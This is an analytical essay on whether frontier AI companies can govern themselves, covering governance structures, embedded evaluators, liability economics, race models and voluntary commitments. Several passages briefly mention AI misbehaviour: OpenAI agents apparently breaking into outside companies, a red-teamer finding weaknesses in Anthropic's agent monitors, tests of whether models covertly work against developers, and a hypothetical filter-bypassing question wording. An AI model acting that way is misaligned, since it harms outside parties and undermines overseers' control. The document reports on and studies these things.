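Public shareholders will have almost no power to control Anthropic by voting under the share structure it disclosed when it filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. On nearly everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a joint company carries 50.1% of the vote, so they would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. They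 have promised to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only once fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days.

Under this structure, shareholders who wanted revenue could not replace Anthropic's managers for delaying a model over safety concerns, but they also could not replace managers who were careless. Whether the structure makes the company safer depends largely on the founders and the trustees. The trustees can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but they had not yet done so, according to The Next Web. The terms of the trust can also change.

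Public shareholders can still sell their shares, which lowers the price and makes it more expensive for the firm to raise money. But they mostly sell when they expect lower profits, and they know little more than customers do about a danger that has not yet caused harm.

Employees know far more about their firm than outsiders do, and people who can build frontier models are hard to replace. When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions, resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that the company should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and safety. His resignation alerted outsiders to a problem they could hardly have discovered themselves.

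But staff do not always use their power to promote caution. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Many of them owned stakes in the company that were at risk of losing value. Managers can also dismiss critics. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside organisations that investigated the July break-in.

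### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety together. Thomas wrote that every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it by April 2026.

An industry body is most useful for problems that its members share. Suppose one company discovers that wording a question a certain way gets it past the company's filters on pathogens. The trick may well work on other companies' models too, and a warning lets them fix the flaw before criminals find it. The first company loses very little by sharing, because the warning reveals nothing that would improve a rival's product. The Forum's members signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange this kind of information.

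If a member decided to release a model the others thought was dangerous, the Forum could expel it, but the company would lose little more than the warnings and some goodwill. Thomas wants Congress to make membership compulsory and give a government agency the final say over the Forum's rules, so that a model could be suspended. This arrangement would no longer be self-governance in the ordinary sense.

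### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing has changed more than any other mechanism. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of abilities such as hacking and planning laboratory work. But companies have often arranged such tests only shortly before a launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the July break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company before anyone else uses it, and some risks depend on how well staff monitor it.

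There are good reasons to put evaluators inside AI companies. In one exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In another, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

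Anthropic went further in October 2026, giving six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

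OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
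| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

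OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but under Apollo's terms it cannot do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also request a delay before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems first. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, since criminals could learn of it from the report, but it could also let a company launch a product before its customers hear of the problem.

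Both companies let evaluators disclose that redactions have affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of its agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the assessors will publish a record of the access they requested and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of its foundation's board, which has the power to delay a release.

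OpenAI gives assessors less access than Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such assessments yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

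Redactions soon proved important under Anthropic's arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the company announced the new access, omitted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had removed the evidence. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is both a safety argument and a commercial one. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White refused to give it the full version. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off.

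In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thought that rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from auditing Anthropic. He also objected that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

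The second objection is more serious. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Bank examiners' reports are usually secret, so METR tells the public more than they do. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and the authority they work for can order the bank to change. If METR found that a model due for launch next week could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could tell Anthropic's managers and publish a warning, perhaps with some details withheld, but it could not stop the launch.

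Still, evaluators with inside access to a company can give customers, insurers and courts warnings they would otherwise lack. A company that ended this access just before an awkward report would also attract attention. The evaluators make the other pressures on companies more effective, provided their reports contain enough information for outsiders to act on.

### What made INPO work

The American nuclear industry is the best precedent for companies policing one another. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but frightened the public and threatened the future of every company that ran a reactor. By December, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American operator joined.

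INPO sends a team, including engineers from other companies, to each plant about every two years. The team watches the operators at work, looks for bad habits and rates the plant. The public does not see the ratings, but the chief executives of other nuclear companies do, which embarrasses whoever runs the worst plant. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident.

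The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Each operator believed that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the industry, so a badly run reactor in another state threatened them too. The law also gave them a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Since 1975, every operator has had to help pay if an accident costs more than private insurance covers. The industry's own mutual insurer also required its members to belong to INPO and later used its ratings to help set premiums.

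INPO's peer pressure also needed a regulator behind it. For years INPO pressed the Philadelphia Electric Company to improve its Peach Bottom plant, and the company did too little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, INPO criticised the company's management to its directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

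AI companies share some of these conditions. There are few of them, so it is easy to notice who is not cooperating, and a scandal at one can affect the rest. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators in. But AI companies are only partly exposed to each other's failures. A household that disliked its local reactor in 1979 could not switch electricity companies, whereas a business can move from one AI model to another in an afternoon. One developer's accident may therefore bring its rivals new customers.

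The other conditions are mostly missing. AI developers have no mutual insurer that could charge a careless member more or refuse to cover it, and no American law makes them share the cost of one another's accidents. No federal agency licenses frontier models, so if a developer ignored an industry inspector's advice, the inspector could not count on a regulator to shut the model down. Inspection is also less mature in AI than in nuclear power. INPO's teams knew what a well-run control room looked like, but Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, said that AI evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

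Developers could create some of these conditions without a new law. They could set up a mutual insurer, make their contracts with it depend on inspections, and let engineers from rival companies take part. Nuclear operators could also have done much of this before 1979, but the industry founded INPO only after a reactor melted down that year, when commercial reactors had been supplying Americans with electricity for more than 20 years.

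## Why competition may defeat self-governance

A safety measure can be worth far more than it costs and still lose money for the company that pays for it, when the harm it prevents would mostly fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality, and the companies that cause it have too little reason to avoid it. Lawsuits and insurance premiums pass some of the cost back to the company, but only a small part if the harm is a catastrophe. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that takes the measure anyway may fall behind one that does not.

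### What a safety step is worth to the company

Suppose an AI company's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. (The numbers here are invented.) The company can cut that chance to 0.05% by spending $200 million a year. This prevents an average of $500 million of harm a year, so society gains two and a half times what the company spends.

The company itself gains much less. If it can pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, halving the chance saves it only 0.05% of that sum, or $25 million, so a company that cares only about money would skip the step.

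A richer company that could pay the whole $1 trillion might skip the step too, because a court might not hold it liable. For example, the victims of an engineered disease might never find out which model helped the person who made it. The step then saves the company $500 million multiplied by the chance that a court holds it liable, which is more than $200 million only if that chance exceeds 40%.

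These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the rule Learned Hand's formula describes, a company that takes the step owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. The step therefore removes its liability for the whole 0.1% risk instead of half of it. That makes the step worth $50 million to the poorer company, still too little to justify taking it, while the richer one will take it if the chance of liability exceeds 20%. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proved a general version of this result. Negligence gives firms that could not pay in full a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, but a firm with few enough assets will be careless under either rule.

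Such a firm also has little reason to insure itself fully. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $30,000 might come to owe $100,000. Seventy percent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that this person could not have paid anyway. A law could make insurance compulsory, but if insurers cannot see how careful their clients are, a fully insured company may take less care than before, because it no longer has even its own assets at stake. This is a worry for frontier AI, where insurers have little data. A law could instead admit only companies with large assets, but Shavell (2005) noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may wrongly keep out poorer ones.

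Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (circulated in 1983, published in 1984) that the choice between lawsuits and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours lawsuits, since a company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent it. Courts also cost little to run until somebody is hurt. But a developer could not pay for a catastrophe and might escape blame for one, and both favour regulation. Lawsuits are probably enough for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but they are not enough for a pathogen made with a model's help, because the developer's knowledge does little to protect the public if the developer has no reason to act on it.

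Shavell also put the comparison into mathematical terms, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Society wants a firm to choose the spending on care, *x*, that makes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

as small as possible, where *h* is the harm from an accident and *p*(*x*) is its probability. The firm instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is what the firm owns. The two are the same only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full.

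Regulators make mistakes too. In the model they cannot tell firms apart, so they set one standard that is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. The best policy is therefore usually a fairly low standard combined with liability, which pushes the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. This does not hold when *q* or *y* is so small that liability adds nothing, as may well be true of an AI catastrophe. A regulator may also know something that firms do not. If an intelligence agency learns that a terrorist group is looking for help with a pathogen, developers that have not heard of it will underestimate the danger and take too little care.

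The argument so far considers only money. Executives also care about their reputations and their own lives, and an AI that escaped human control might kill them along with everybody else. If fear of that were enough to make them careful, the case for self-governance would be much stronger. But people who fear a disaster may still neglect safety if they expect a rival to build powerful AI first.

### Racing to the precipice

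*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

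A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, so the cut brings the team an average of *εes*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, at an average cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens when

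*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With five teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, safety falls to 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. No team gains from this, because they all cut safety by the same amount and each still has a one in five chance of winning, as it would if all five had chosen complete safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem among AI companies, which can all end up spending less on safety than they would like while their relative positions barely change.

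For *μ* = 2, which makes ability count for more and recklessness for less, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

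More teams and more hostility both raise the risk here, as one would expect. It is more surprising that knowledge raises it too.

A team that knows only its own ability cannot react to how close the race is, but it takes more risks when it is weak, because it is otherwise unlikely to win. When the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team, *D*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, for a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins safely instead. The second team will therefore leave the leader alone only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which means the leader's safety can be no higher than *D*/*e*. If the margin is 0.1 and *e* is 1, the leader's safety can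 be no higher than 0.1, which leaves at least a 90% chance of disaster.

There are exceptions. When *μ* and *e* are both low, the race can be safer if all teams know each other's abilities than if each team knows only its own. If teams know only their own ability and *μ* is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

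### What this means for openness

None of this justifies secrecy about safety. In the model, the danger comes from teams knowing how close each one is to winning. An accident report or a better way to test for deception can make every team safer without revealing who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement.

Some information reveals both the danger and a company's progress. From METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the public learned something about the danger and rivals learned how fast Anthropic was moving. A public ranking of AI systems by ability is closer to the kind of information that raises the risk in the model. But companies can already judge one another's products by using them, so the model's safest case, in which nobody knows anything, is not really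 available.

Companies could go further and publish the research itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that if every lab immediately published all its findings, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings. Foreign rivals would read what was published, and criminals could too.

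Gan separates two reasons why AI labs race. Each lab wants the commercial prize for being early, and each considers only part of the danger that its speed creates for the whole industry. In the main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on speed, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, the chance would be 12%. If the prize remained but each lab took full account of the danger from its own research, it would be 33%. This suggests that making developers take full account of the risks they create would greatly reduce the danger but would not end the race.

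Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Both figures are assumptions, so the results are not predictions. They show how much the two outcomes can differ when the labs are identical and the only obstacle is that they cannot agree.

### Reasons to be careful anyway

Safety can be a selling point. The $50 billion company in the first example would take the safety step if doing so also brought in $175 million of extra profit a year. If the company has $20 billion in sales and keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, it would need to sell only just under 2% more. But customers cannot see many of the most important precautions, and sometimes they prefer the harmful product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of recommendation algorithms, which spread addictive content despite healthy competition between the companies that use them.

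Safety work can also improve a product. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Companies adopted it without a law requiring them to. But labs may respond to better safety methods by moving faster, which cancels some of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old pace. Because the racing labs speed up in response, the chance falls only to 66%.

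A leader with a comfortable margin can be careful without losing the lead, as Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

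The researchers found no difference in how careful players were when the maximum was 60% and when it was 90%, though they had predicted more care at 90%. Players were much more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to choose it when they were behind. *Against racing to AGI* similarly claims that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race.

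Players who were ahead took fewer risks, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from an unplanned analysis, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis. Winners had also chosen Unsafe more often than losers, on average, so some leaders may get ahead by being reckless. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, but if a company that is falling behind becomes reckless with frontier AI, its accident can harm everyone, including the careful leader.

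### Meeting the same rivals again

Armstrong and colleagues model a race that happens only once, but real developers expect to compete with the same rivals for years. The prospect of later losses can deter cheating, as in the repeated game between two countries.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies each earn $10 billion a year while both spend three months testing every new model. If one skips the tests, it launches early and earns $14 billion that year. The other then skips them too, and both earn $8 billion a year afterward because frequent faults put customers off. The company that skipped first has gained $4 billion once and loses $2 billion in every later year.

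Let *d* be the chance that the market lasts another year, rather than ending with one company so far ahead that the other no longer matters. The expected number of later years is *d*/(1 − *d*). Cheating does not pay if 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 4, which requires *d* to be at least two thirds. If the honest company takes two years to notice, the cheat collects the extra $4 billion twice, and *d* must be at least 82% to deter cheating.

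The argument from repeated dealings therefore works well for an ordinary market but is much weaker when companies expect someone to win outright soon. It also depends on companies being able to detect cheating. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace if they can hide their capabilities. Companies trying to keep a bargain need to know more about one another, even though companies in a one-off race may be safer knowing less.

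The punishment also endangers the public. An AI company punishes a careless rival by becoming careless itself, whereas members of an ordinary cartel punish a cheat by cutting prices, which is good for customers. Expelling the rival from the Frontier Model Forum would be safer, but it is probably too mild a penalty to deter a company that stands to gain $4 billion.

### Antitrust law

If every lab would rather slow down but none will do so alone, they could agree to slow down together, but in the United States that may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement.

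Good intentions may not protect an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Judges have reason to be suspicious when rivals cooperate in the name of the public good. In the 1950s American car makers agreed to work together on pollution controls and share the patents. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay the controls, and the companies settled.

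Still, antitrust law is a limited obstacle. It does not stop a lab from slowing down by itself. Rivals can generally warn one another about security flaws or work out a common way to run a test. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not cover joint attempts to persuade the government. But antitrust law may well block a private agreement on speed or release dates, the kind of agreement that would do most to end the race.

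Congress could permit such agreements under supervision. Thomas points out that more than 3,000 American securities firms follow common rules of conduct without breaking antitrust law, because Congress provided for the industry body that writes the rules. But a careless exemption for AI would let companies divide up the market in the name of safety. It also would not bind a foreign lab that refused to join.

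### Why the heads of AI labs ask for rules

By April 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for regulation, according to Thomas. In September Dario Amodei publicly called for slower AI development, with the support of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk (Chen, 2026, *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*). Industry leaders rarely ask for limits on their own industry, and people disagree about why these leaders did.

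AI firms that call for regulation may be sincere. A lab that wants to be careful but would fall behind if it acted alone should want a rule that binds its rivals too. Anthropic gave this reasoning when it dropped one of its own promises, saying it saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Rules may also help the companies that are already ahead. Large labs can pay for lawyers and audits that would strain a smaller competitor's budget. Chen reported that 26 state attorneys general had urged Congress to pass safety and transparency laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. He is probably right about new frontier developers, but less so about smaller companies that a badly drafted law might cover. He also does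 not address a subtler advantage for the leader, which would stay ahead if a rule held every company to the same pace.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined President Trump in an accord on "super intelligence". It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies may have wanted a law and accepted what was on offer, or they may have preferred a voluntary accord all along. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, and the companies' response to that would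 be better evidence of what they want.

Even if it were legally binding, the accord as written would not end the race, because it sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to about 4%.

The two readings can also be reconciled. The common rule in Gan's model is the one that leaves the labs best off as a group, with no weight given to anyone else's losses, so even entirely selfish labs would want it. Similarly, in 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, came out in favour of international limits to protect the ozone layer while it was working on substitutes it could sell. The limits were a good idea even though DuPont stood to profit. Legislators can therefore check whether a proposed rule restrains the companies that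 asked for it at least as much as it restrains their smaller competitors, without having to decide whether those companies are sincere.

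## Whether firms have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies made two large sets of safety promises before the accord of September 2026, one to the White House in 2023 and one at the Seoul summit in 2024. Their record on those promises is the best evidence of whether they will keep the new ones.

A company may break a promise because it never meant to keep it, because keeping it would put it at a disadvantage to its rivals, or because nobody could tell what the promise required. Fines can deter a dishonest company, but one that fears its rivals needs a rule that binds them too. A vague promise needs clearer wording before anyone can enforce it.

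### The White House promises

Seven companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has more or less stolen the model.

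*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

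| Promise | Average score | Companies with 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-made sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% | 0 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | 0 |
| Red-team models | 35% | 6 |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

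The last row has two sets of figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its summary lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points for protecting model weights, but its detailed table gives Palantir full marks.

Either figure probably reflects companies not disclosing what they do more than neglect. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Describing a company's defences in detail could help a thief, and every company already has a selfish reason to stop rivals from stealing its product, even without disclosing how. Non-disclosure is a much less likely explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws. A reward works only if people know about it, so a company that has never advertised one probably doesn't offer one.

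Some scores are also too generous. Half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, yet nearly all of these companies got full credit for marking such content. Without the four indicators on this promise, the average for all 16 companies falls from 53% to about 47%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

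The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, nearly a quarter, and Wang and colleagues named the ambiguity of the promises as a core reason. Journalists and customers, without the scorers' detailed rubric, would find it even harder to judge whether a company had kept its word. The researchers recommended that future promises specify what would count as evidence of completion, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps after six months.

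It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices, though that group may also have taken them more seriously. A promise to test models doesn't change the behavior of a company that would have tested them anyway. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers need similar companies that did not make it, but nearly every leading American developer had signed.

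### A comparison from the chemical industry

Researchers could compare companies that joined Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry, with companies that did not. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. In 1988 the main American trade association made its members adopt the programme, which included codes on preventing pollution and accidents. Many chemical companies stayed outside the association, but American law required plants to report how much toxic material they released whether or not their owners had joined.

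Andrew King and Michael Lenox used these reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to compare members' plants with others between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than was usual for their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. The association had no independent inspections or serious penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from the programme's good name without doing what it required.

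Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants. In a separate study that year, however, they estimated that membership reduced accidents by more than two thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours.

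If AI companies behave similarly, they will keep the promises that also protect or advertise their products. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that all 16 companies published information about what their models can do. Promises that mainly protect strangers, for instance from a pathogen made with a model's help, are the most likely to need penalties for breaking them. The comparison is imperfect because pollution happens every day and researchers can measure it, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. It still shows how much researchers depended on a law that forced companies to publish the data.

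### The Seoul promises and the AI Safety Index

A different group of 16 companies, including Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. This was a better promise than most of those made to the White House, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

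Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Neither company faced a penalty. Vague wording cannot excuse a missing document, and competition is a poor excuse too, because a framework takes few resources to write. Z.ai had promised to publish a framework, though it may have thought that obeying Chinese regulators was enough.

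For the Index, seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) reported that DeepSeek, xAI and Meta were near the bottom on existential safety in the previous edition. Meta has since climbed to fourth place overall.

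The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies in several areas of safety. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-. Grades were much worse for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI that could surpass people. No company did better than a D+, and six of the nine failed.

The experts' comments on the frameworks are more informative than the grades. They found no procedure at xAI linking a dangerous test result to the decision whether to release a model. OpenAI's executives could override its internal safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A company can therefore keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework on time even if the framework barely limits what the company does. The companies also have less excuse for vagueness here than in the White House promises,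 because they wrote the frameworks themselves.

The Index measures how careful a company is, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek got a failing grade, for example, though it had signed neither set of commitments. The grades are also opinions, and the Institute that publishes them is a campaigning organisation. But the Institute's finding that companies have retreated from their promises rests on documents that anyone can compare.

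Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement for it.

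All four companies had promised at Seoul not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, so their retreat is the closest the leading developers have come to breaking a promise. They could defend it on the grounds that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, but this is not reassuring, because it means a company can decide that a risk is tolerable when its rivals are already running it.

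### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's case is the most revealing of these because the company had made the firmest-sounding promise and explained at length why it changed its mind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. A later version described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

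Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

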